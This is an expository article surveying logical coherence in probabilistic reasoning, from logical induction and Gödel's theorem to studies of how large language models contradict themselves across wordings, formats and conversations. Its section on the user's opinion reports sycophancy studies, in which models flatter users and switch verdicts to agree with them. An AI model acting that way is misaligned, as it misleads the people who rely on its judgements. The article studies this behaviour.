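A reasoner with limited computing power can give absurd answers early on. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine one that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two statements, A and B. On day 17 it gives B a probability of 0.01 but "A and B" a probability of 0.12. The probability of A given B is defined as the second number divided by the first, which here is 1,200%.

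No program can calculate, in general, how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the statement's price must be within that margin of 1 if the statement is a theorem. We could then test any statement by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the statement is a theorem, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price will settle below 1, so for some margin the price will still be too low after the computed day. This test would decide whether any statement is provable, which no program can do for a system that includes arithmetic.

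The algorithm is also extremely slow, and one can't direct it toward a particular question. Its designers write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and see them as a theoretical ideal from which others might derive practical methods.

It is also unclear whether logical inductors meet the total evidence requirement when a new idea changes what old evidence means. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory long before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and they rightly counted the old observations in favour of the new theory. An ideal Bayesian has every hypothesis in mind from the start, so it takes such evidence into account as soon as the evidence arrives. A limited reasoner thinks of some hypotheses later and has to go back to evidence it has already used. Garrabrant and colleagues leave this problem open.

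Logical induction shows that a reasoner can have principled probabilities for unproved statements without being omniscient. But it doesn't specify how coherent a reasoner should be after an hour of computing, so it can't be used as a standard for a real system's answers. Checking small groups of statements for coherence is a much weaker test, but anyone can apply it today.

### Gödel's limit

Some limits would remain even with unlimited time. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his second incompleteness theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof. The theorem is that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

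The argument uses a statement G, which amounts to "this system has no proof of G". Suppose the system proved G. It could verify that proof by arithmetic, and so would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, so G is true. The system can carry out this argument and so prove "if this system is consistent, then G". A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then have a proof of G.

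Under the theorem, a reasoner may still be consistent, and someone outside it may be able to check that. For example, standard set theory proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, though we then have to trust set theory. A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because by the principle of explosion an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the claim that it is consistent.

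A reasoner that works with probabilities can still have well-founded confidence in its axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor based on arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction in any proof of up to a million symbols, or a billion, or any other length that a program can specify. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until a contradiction was found could do this too. But if an efficient program can list a set of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor also learns to doubt their consistency, often long before a proof search finds the contradictions. The probability it assigns to arithmetic having no contradiction at all stays below 1, because arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

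Logical inductors also trust their own future judgement to a degree. If a logical inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 0.95, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.95 now. The exceptions are statements about its own probabilities, where knowing the exact future number would let it do better than its future self. Gödel's theorem prevents a reasoner from proving that its own reasoning is sound, but doesn't rule out this kind of trust.

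### The consistent reasoning paradox

The consistent reasoning paradox, a theorem from 2024, limits path independence more directly. It states that for some kinds of problem, any computer program that always gives an answer must be wrong infinitely often. Such a program therefore can't be right on one wording of every problem and also treat equivalent wordings alike, because it would then be right on every wording.

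The problems are common in applied mathematics. They include linear programming, which minimizes a quantity, such as cost, while meeting a set of requirements, and the lasso, which fits a simple formula to data. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of a true solution. The crucial assumption is that a question may describe a number indirectly, by giving a procedure that calculates it to any desired accuracy. "One half" and "the number this procedure calculates" can therefore describe the same number.

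Suppose a builder wants to buy a tonne of sand as cheaply as possible and must decide how much to order from each of two suppliers, A and B. A charges exactly €100 a tonne. The only correct answer is to buy all the sand from B if B charges slightly less, and all of it from A if B charges slightly more. If the prices are equal, any split is correct.

Now suppose the question describes B's price by a procedure that runs the program that has to answer the question, with this same question as input, and waits for its answer. If the program recommends buying mostly from A, the procedure makes B slightly cheaper, and otherwise it makes B slightly more expensive. The longer the program takes, the smaller the change, so one can calculate the price to any accuracy by running the program for long enough. Any answer the program gives is wrong, but it might answer correctly if the question gave the same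 price as an ordinary decimal.

If every program fails on at least one description, then every program fails on infinitely many. If a program failed on only finitely many, we could store the correct answers to those and get a program that never fails, which the same construction rules out.

Comparing an answer with a correct one doesn't always reveal a mistake. Suppose the program recommends buying from B, and a reliable source reports that buying from A is a correct solution. The program is wrong if A is cheaper, but right if the prices are equal. No program can always tell an exact tie from a tiny difference that further calculation would uncover. The theorem also rules out a program that makes random choices, always finishes, and detects such errors with, say, a 60% chance of being right in every case.

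The paradox applies to any program, however fast, but only if the program has to answer every question and the questions may contain such procedures. A program can compare prices exactly if they are all ordinary decimals. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often real users would ask a question that triggers the paradox, and the example had to be built against one particular program. The theorem is a good reason not to promise consistency across every possible wording, but it is weak evidence about how consistent a system can be in ordinary use.

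A program can avoid these errors if it is allowed to reply "I don't know". It calculates B's price within a known margin of error and answers only if the result differs from €100 by more than that margin. If B charges €99.90, the program may reply "I don't know" at first, but it will recommend B once its calculation is accurate to within four cents. With more time it answers more questions, and it never has to take back an answer.

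If the prices are exactly equal, this program returns "I don't know" however long it runs, although any answer would be correct. It can't determine whether more time would help, so someone has to decide when to stop it. With the same amount of computation, it may also reach an answer from one description of a price but not from another. It therefore satisfies a weaker form of path independence, in which some valid paths may not have reached a conclusion yet, but no two reach conflicting conclusions.

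## How often large models contradict themselves

Large language models often violate even this weaker form of path independence. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 60% that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026. In a separate conversation, it gave a probability of 80% that Russia would control at least 75%. Russia can't control 75% of the region without controlling 70%, so the second probability shouldn't be higher than the first.

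*Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested models for logical consistency on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. *Incoherent probability judgments in large language models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' probabilities violate simple identities, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. *Consistency checks for language model forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) scored forecasts by how much someone could profit by betting against them.

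### Reworded questions

A model can contradict itself without stating any probabilities. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of questions, each with a base question and logical rewordings of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but its answers were consistent in only 60.3% of the families. The larger GPT-5.4 was equally accurate and was consistent in 86.6% of the families. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained for reasoning, was consistent in 96.9%.

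Changing a sentence to the passive voice hardly affected GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 98.7%. It scored only 72.4% on contrapositives, which turn "if the alarm is on, the light is red" into "if the light isn't red, the alarm isn't on". These two sentences mean the same thing, but seeing that takes a logical step. Most of the contradictions therefore came from the logic of the rewordings, not from unfamiliar phrasing. An ordinary benchmark would miss them because it asks each question only one way.

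### A direct answer and the sum of its parts

Potash compared each model's direct answer, such as its probability that the textile plant will close, with the answer implied by its probabilities for the separate cases. Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.35 when asked directly, but the probabilities it gives for the parts of the question combine to 0.30. The log-odds are −0.62 and −0.85, so the gap in log-odds is 0.23. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. On this scale, the difference between 1% and 2% counts as much as the difference between 33% and 50%.

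The main comparison covers 90 items of three kinds. Some are about news sources, like the textile plant example, and others are inspection logs from a faulty machine. The rest are claims that combine several smaller claims, with invented names so no model could answer from memory. Some items state every number, while others use words such as "usually". The seven models come from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), DeepSeek, xAI (Grok), Google (Gemini) and Z.ai (GLM).

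| Model | Mean gap | Lasting gap | Wording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

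For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. These two models did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount, but both were significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

A gap can have two sources. The model's answers may simply vary with the wording, or they may disagree in the same way however one asks. To separate these, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the gaps for one question are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, they average zero and the model is only unstable. If they are +0.5, +0.4 and +0.6, the contradiction lasts. An average of three gaps still contains a third of the variance that wording causes in a single gap, so Potash subtracted that part:

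lasting gap = √(mean of *r̄*² − *σ*²/3)

Here *r̄* is a question's average gap over the three wordings, and *σ* is the wording noise.

Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap and nearly the same wording noise, but Gemini's lasting gap is more than twice as large. Averaging several answers from each model would remove most of GLM's incoherence but leave Gemini's. DeepSeek's answers agreed almost exactly on most items but were far apart on a few. Its lasting gap is larger than its mean gap because squaring gives those few items a lot of weight.

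These estimates come from only 83 cases. The lasting gap is statistically distinguishable from zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT, but the uncertainty is too large to show that Opus has less lasting incoherence than GPT.

A fixed adjustment can't correct the lasting gaps, because they vary mostly from item to item. On average, Haiku's direct answers were higher than the sum of their parts and Gemini's were lower, but these tendencies explain only a small share of the gaps.

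All seven models were nearly coherent when an item stated every number and required only a short calculation. The largest gaps came from compound claims with verbal evidence, where the mean gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Verbal evidence alone doesn't explain these large gaps, because the same two models had mean gaps of only 0.08 and 0.11 on verbal inspection logs.

A model can also get every part right and still give a different direct answer. In a separate set of items, Potash tested questions about what would happen if someone intervened. One item has a table of 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians charged some slowly and some fast, and the question is how likely a battery would be to keep most of its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek correctly gave the older line a share of 0.54 and the newer line 0.46. It also gave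 the correct success rates for slow charging, 110 out of 139 and 22 out of 57. These parts combine to

0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605

DeepSeek's direct answer was 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had in fact charged slowly. Most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked better. GLM made the same kind of mistake on this item. On the other items of this kind, the models' direct answers almost exactly matched the values implied by their parts.

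### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence in 15 models by the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against them. They gave each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" means at least about one standard deviation. These ranges can form 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "a small fall or a small rise". The models answered each question in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and day.

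In the earlier example, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for either. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two events from the model and sells it a third of a ticket on "either", paying 0.2611 and receiving 0.2722. If the return falls in one of the two ranges, the bookmaker collects a third of a unit and pays out the same amount. Otherwise, no ticket pays. The bookmaker keeps 0.0111 in every case.

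The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, so making Mistral Small's probabilities coherent on a typical day would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B, the change would be about 0.2 points, which is small but still about 40 times the most that rounding could produce.

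The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B for their remaining experiments. Its answers became less coherent when they added questions linking two stocks or several days. Adding questions can only raise the measure of incoherence, so they also compared sets with the same number of questions. The sets with closer logical links between questions still allowed a larger profit.

Irrelevant remarks had a much stronger effect. The researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, some by a factor of about ten. Incoherence increased most with a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%.

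The forecasts should be consistent with each other even if a person's gut feeling or optimism is weak evidence about the stock. The same note accompanied every question, including questions about an event and its negation, which can't both have a probability of 70%.

Relevant information didn't always help either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but adding the company's name or a news headline made it less coherent. So did instructing it to count the past returns and start from those frequencies, though this seems like sensible advice.

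Randomness explains little of this. When the researchers asked the same questions five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time, so averaging reduced the profit only modestly. Repeating a question in the same words is therefore a poor check on a model like this one, which can give the same incoherent answers each time.

### One conversation or several

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell to about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but asking about two loosely related events together made the forecasts less coherent.

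*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar contrast for questions about politics, markets and technology. Its 30 scenarios test three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

- An event and its negation must add up to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and 88% that it would not.
- A stricter condition can't be more probable than a looser one, as in the Donbass example.
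- Two wordings of one question must get the same probability. Gemini gave 3% for "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but 10% for a death toll that reached "four figures".

When each question had its own conversation, the three models broke most of these rules in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions followed one another in a single conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios, and Google's open model Gemma 4 broke one in one of the 30. The older Qwen 2.5 also did much better.

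The high rates across conversations partly reflect a strict standard. Any deviation counts as a violation, so 50% and 51% for two wordings would count as much as 3% and 10%. Each scenario for the second rule has six thresholds, which gives 15 pairs in which the order could be wrong. One pair of wordings is not really equivalent, because a court can "block" a restriction temporarily without "striking it down". These rates are a poor measure of how large the contradictions are. But the same standard applied within a single conversation, so it doesn't explain the difference between the two settings.

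The models can evidently apply these rules when their earlier answers are visible. But a model that has just given 35% for a blockade can subtract to get 65% for no blockade, even if 35% is a bad estimate. In practice, different users ask in separate conversations, so the answers they get can be inconsistent with each other.

### Agreement without commitment

A model can also look consistent because it hardly ever takes a position. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave four small open models 204 logic problems. For each problem they asked whether the premises imply a conclusion, and separately whether they imply its negation. They took the probability of "Yes" as the next token in each case. If these probabilities are *p* and *q*, the violation is

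max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)

A sum below 1 isn't a violation, because the premises may imply neither the conclusion nor its negation. But a model that answers "No" to every question gets a perfect score without doing any logic.

Qwen2.5-3B came close to this. Its average violation was 0.025, the lowest of the four models, but it took a position on just 7.4% of the problems. Taking a position means giving one of the two questions a "Yes" probability of at least 0.6 and well above the other. The model took no position about equally often whether the conclusion was true, false or undecided, so this wasn't a response to the undecided cases in particular. TinyLlama took a position on 79.4% of the problems, but *p* + *q* exceeded 1 on every one.

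These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how large ones behave. The flaw in the measure is more general, since a model that answered 0.5 to every question about the textile plant would have no gap. Potash avoids this by measuring accuracy separately. GPT-6.1 Sol had both the smallest average error and the smallest average gap, so its coherence didn't come from giving uninformative answers.

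A stock forecaster who ignores the data and gives each of the four ranges a probability of 1/4 is coherent. Across the 14 events, this forecaster's average Brier score is 3/14, or about 0.214, whatever the stock does. The 15 models averaged between 0.197 and 0.216, so the least accurate did slightly worse than this forecaster and the most accurate did only slightly better.

### Contradiction as a sign of error

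Consistency tests are most useful where nobody knows the right answer yet, if contradictions are a sign of mistakes. Potash's results support that link. Within each of the seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, and the rank correlations were between 0.40 and 0.62. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1.

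Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. If the direct answer is 0.2 from the truth and the combined answer is 0.3 from it, the two answers can be at most 0.5 apart. So when the gap is large, at least one answer must be badly wrong. But both answers can be wrong in the same direction, which leaves only a small gap between them. Even when the gap was at most 0.1, the models' average errors were between 0.21 and 0.41.

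For items with verbal evidence, Potash calculated the "truth" from hidden numbers assigned to words like "usually". Some of the measured error on these items may simply come from a model interpreting those words differently, though this doesn't affect the gap.

The gap also doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was above 0.5, the combined answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini, but in only 38% for DeepSeek and 28% for Haiku. Over all cases, the combined answer was closer less than half the time for every model. A large gap is a good reason to check the question in another way, but no general reason to prefer the answer that took more steps.

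Andrews and Sarkar found a related pattern across models, with the more coherent ones tending to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Some of the newer models may have seen the actual stock returns in training, which makes their accuracy harder to interpret. Coherence separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did, since 101 of the 105 possible pairs differed significantly in guaranteed profit but only 32 in Brier score. A test of coherence can therefore detect differences between models that a test of accuracy would need many more resolved forecasts to detect.

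### Longer reasoning

Potash found no sign that models contradict themselves less when they reason for longer. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used roughly 9 to 18 times as many and had larger gaps. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. For all seven models, the wording that led to more reasoning had neither a larger nor a smaller gap.

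Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. This sounds like a conflict with Potash, but they measure something else. They asked each question at least 30 times and divided the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

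The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

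This measure and Potash's can change independently. A weather service that always gives 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for a dry day has no variance, but it contradicts itself every time. Variance's share of the error can also rise while a model improves. If training reduces the squared bias from 0.08 to 0.01 and the variance from 0.02 to 0.01, the share rises from 20% to 50%, although the answers vary less.

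The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison within each question. A long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, so the greater scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. This doesn't refute the correlation, but it makes it risky to conclude that reasoning itself makes models erratic. Another result from Hägele and colleagues also gives reason for caution, since error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget. An unusually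 long reasoning trace may just be a sign that an attempt has run into difficulty.

Averaging several answers also reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. It does not change bias, and it would not remove Gemini's lasting gaps in Potash's test.

More reasoning can still help a weaker model. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* found that a high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. All of Potash's models already reasoned before answering. The two results are compatible if some reasoning prevents many contradictions and further reasoning prevents few.

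### Answers and beliefs

All these tests compare answers, which Andrews and Sarkar caution may not reflect anything that should be called a belief. The same contradictions could arise if a model has a single estimate but expresses it badly, or if it has no estimate until someone asks.

The method used to measure a model's probabilities can even reverse the apparent fault. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on short texts to which exactly one of three labels applies. The model was asked whether a label applies and, separately, whether it doesn't, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. The sum averaged about 0.74 when calculated from the model's token probabilities for "yes" and "no". By this method, the model leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. The sum averaged about 1.05 when the model was asked to state its probabilities.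 The model therefore seems to doubt too much by the first method and believe too much by the second, and it isn't obvious that either set of numbers reflects what it really believes. Mohammad and Hasan's measure would also have missed the low sums, since it counts only sums above 1.

Coherent answers in one format are weak evidence about how a model handles uncertainty in general, because a model can follow the rules of probability when it gives numbers and still break them when it reasons in words. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities in one fixed format, found them coherent, and argued that the model seems to have a consistent internal model of probability. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested how models reason with the word "probably", and reports results that contradict this conclusion.

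Smolin and Wilder found that strong models' stated probabilities predict their decisions and bets. This is better evidence of something like a belief, because it connects different kinds of behaviour. But Smolin and Wilder's hidden number is a statistical summary of a model's responses, and such a summary can be good even if the model contains no single estimate for each question.

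## Where inconsistency enters large models

A language model's answers may not all come from the same underlying estimate, because nothing in its training requires them to. Contradictions can enter at every stage, from the training text to the arithmetic of the computer that runs the model. Some of these causes should shrink as models improve, while others could persist or grow.

### Authors who disagree

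A model learns by predicting text written by people who disagree with one another. Suppose two gardening writers produce equal amounts of text. One always claims that comfrey tea keeps aphids away, and the other always denies it. The believer writes formally 70% of the time and casually 30%, and the sceptic does the reverse. The believer therefore writes 70% of the formal passages and 30% of the casual ones, so a perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal opening and 0.3 after a casual one.

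Dragonevskiy proves in general that if each author uses their favourite style with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2, the predictor's two probabilities differ by exactly *ρ*, which is 0.4 here. As with the weather service, a bookmaker can trade on the difference, and here keeps 40 cents per ticket whether or not the tea works. Within each style the model is coherent, since its probabilities for the claim and its negation add up to 1.

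Training discourages the consistent answer. A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, and training lowers the average loss. The inconsistent pair, 0.7 and 0.3, has an average loss of 0.611, lower than the 0.693 of a predictor that gives the claim 0.5 in both styles. More text or a larger model can't change this. If a better model recognises authors by subtler signs, the gap between the two probabilities could widen, and it would reach 1 if the style always identified the author.

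Style is evidence about the author, so one can object that the predictor reasons correctly. Dragonevskiy grants this and doesn't claim that the model misapplies Bayes' rule. He argues that the evidence loses its value when people start asking the model questions, because the person asking chooses the style, and casual typing is no evidence about aphids. The model still treats the style as a sign of who will write the next sentence, which helps it predict text but doesn't help users who need an answer about the tea.

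This reply is convincing when two prompts mean the same thing. But "Why did the bridge close?" implies that the bridge closed, so a model may reasonably answer it differently from "Did the bridge close?" Dragonevskiy therefore applies the requirement only to changes in wording or format that the model's deployer has declared irrelevant to the meaning.

The theorem describes a perfect predictor of an invented body of text, while real assistants go through further training. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that probabilities were close to coherent within one question format. A bookmaker could use differences between formats, or between a claim and its negation, to guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The theorem predicts the differences between formats, though they could have other causes. Dragonevskiy attributes contradictions within one format to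 separate causes, such as limited capacity and trouble with negation.

### Scoring each answer alone

Later training turns the predictor into an assistant, but it still scores one answer at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the two usual methods. In supervised training, the developer has a collection of prompts *x* with desired answers *y*, and adjusts the model to maximise

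Σ log *p*(*y*|*x*)

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer *ŷ*, and training maximises the average reward, which depends on *x* and *ŷ*. Neither formula contains a term that compares the answers to two different prompts.

Suppose a model tells one user that a bridge opened in 1931 and tells another that it opened after the Second World War. If the training data include the right answer only to the first user's question, the model gets a perfect score and training doesn't directly correct the second answer. That answer may still improve as a side effect, because the same parameters produce both, but training doesn't check whether the two agree.

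Scoring answers alone could still produce a consistent model. Correct answers agree with one another, so a model that got everything right would also be consistent. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency may emerge this way if the data are regular and broad enough and the model is expressive enough to capture the patterns. They doubt this will happen in practice, because developers are running out of new text while inconsistencies persist.

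Their doubt is strongest for questions without an answer key. As models answer more school mathematics and geography questions correctly, their answers to those questions should contradict each other less. But nobody can score a forecast about the end of next year or a judgement about an ambiguous contract during training. A model can improve on everything its developers can score and still be inconsistent on these questions.

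### Facts stored in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model could learn a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Some facts gave the name first and others gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

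When the training text gave the description first, the model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the text gave the name first, the model answered the same kind of question correctly 0% of the time, and it didn't give the correct name a higher probability than a random one.

The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't identify Tom Cruise as her son. Berglund and colleagues called this evidence tentative because they couldn't see GPT-4's training text, which probably mentions the celebrity first much more often.

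If the prompt contained the fact in one direction, the models could state it in the other. The likely explanation for their failures is that training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" teaches a model to predict the title after the name, not the name after the title. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled experiments. Models failed because of the word order in training, not because they misunderstood inverse relations, and training on both orders largely removed the problem.

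The internet doesn't state every fact in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trace the persistence of the problem to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely. Even in trillions of tokens of training text, many facts appear only a few times, perhaps always in the same order.

Recent models do much better but can still fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage that leads up to the fact and seeing if it could complete it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25% to 33% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first. Models also did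 worse on questions that reversed the order of the original text than on those that followed it.

The gap disappeared on multiple-choice questions and narrowed when the models reasoned before answering. So the models had usually stored the fact but couldn't always retrieve it in the reverse direction. In such a case, a model contradicts itself if it names somebody else, but not if it replies "I don't know".

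Even a model that answers in both directions may have learned the fact separately for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which sometimes meant predicting the name from the rest of the sentence. This raised accuracy on reversed questions to between 16.7% and 100%, depending on the method and the set of facts. When they never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero.

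The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple statistical test couldn't reliably distinguish the step between them from the step to some other fact. This suggests that a model stores the two separately, although the test would miss a more complicated link. If so, correcting one could leave the other unchanged and create a new contradiction. The gap in recall should continue to shrink as models are trained on more text and reason more, but that alone doesn't give a model a single record of each fact.

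### The user's opinion

A prompt can change an answer even when the question stays the same. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when the user is wrong. Pres and colleagues treat it as a failure of consistency. Each reply can look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite view.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how seven models judge a case independently with how they answer the person involved. Some of the cases come from people asking online whether they had behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict from "in the wrong" to "not in the wrong" least often, at a rate of 27.7%, and never changed it in the other direction. A model may soften its reply out of tact without changing its verdict, but the person reading the reply can't tell whether the verdict has changed.

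A user's opinion can be real evidence, unlike the remark about coffee that disturbed GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. Someone who writes "I think the answer is Lisbon" may know something, and the model should then take the opinion into account under the total evidence requirement. *BASIL* (2025) separates this from sycophancy by asking for the same probability with no opinion, with an unnamed person's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. It measures whether the opinion moves the model further from the answer that Bayes' rule gives. If the model knows nothing about either person, "someone thinks" and "I think" should have the same effect.

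How often a model changes its answer is a poor measure of how much weight it gives a user's claim, because switching also depends on how confident the model was at the start. Suppose a user's remark always divides the odds of the correct answer by 4. A model that starts with odds of 9 to 1 drops to 2.25 to 1 and keeps its answer, while one that starts at 3 to 1 drops below even odds and switches. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and warns that a released model may change its answers less often than its base version (the model before assistant training) while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

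Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models sycophantic, or inclined to agree with users. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models already agreed with users before any assistant training. The blogger nostalgebraist reran their test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy until later training. Both stages could contribute. In ordinary text, people often reply to an opinion by agreeing with it, so a stated opinion helps a model predict the next sentence. Later training rewards replies that people like, and Pres and colleagues note that this can reward agreement too. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them.

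A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines cases where a wrong opinion in the prompt changes an answer that would otherwise be correct. Information about the opinion reaches the last token of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves the answer, and it then biases the retrieval. So in these cases the model doesn't first settle on the correct answer and then suppress it to agree with the opinion.

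Better models should give in to users less often on questions whose answers they know firmly, but greater ability doesn't seem to remove the tendency to agree with users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. Since 2024, newer models have been slightly more sycophantic than older ones, but the trend is not statistically significant.

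### The position of the evidence

An ideal Bayesian reaches the same conclusion regardless of the order in which it conditions on the evidence, but a language model reads a prompt from beginning to end, and the same item can have a different effect depending on where it appears.

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave several GPT, Llama and Qwen models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere. They revealed the same points in different orders, with the most informative ones either early or late. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task, ends in the same state whatever the order, but the language models could end with different predictions and levels of confidence. When the informative points came late, the models stayed confident in a poor guess for longer.

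When a model gave all the values in one response rather than in separate ones, the values were more consistent with each other but matched the points it had seen less closely, because each new value depended partly on those it had just written. The tests used older models that answered without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with results from published biology. A typical question is how likely a drug is to increase the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. They placed one strong supporting result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten and filled the other places with the same neutral results in the same order. In another test, they showed the models a supporting result, its mirror image pointing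 the other way, and then both together. They measured how far the effect of both results together on the odds differed from their separate effects combined.

The table gives both measures in decibans, where 10 is a tenfold change in the odds. A positive number in the middle column means the result counted for more when it came first. The researchers made the Ibis0 family of models by training Qwen3 further on these questions.

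| Model | First position compared with later ones | Error in combining opposite results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
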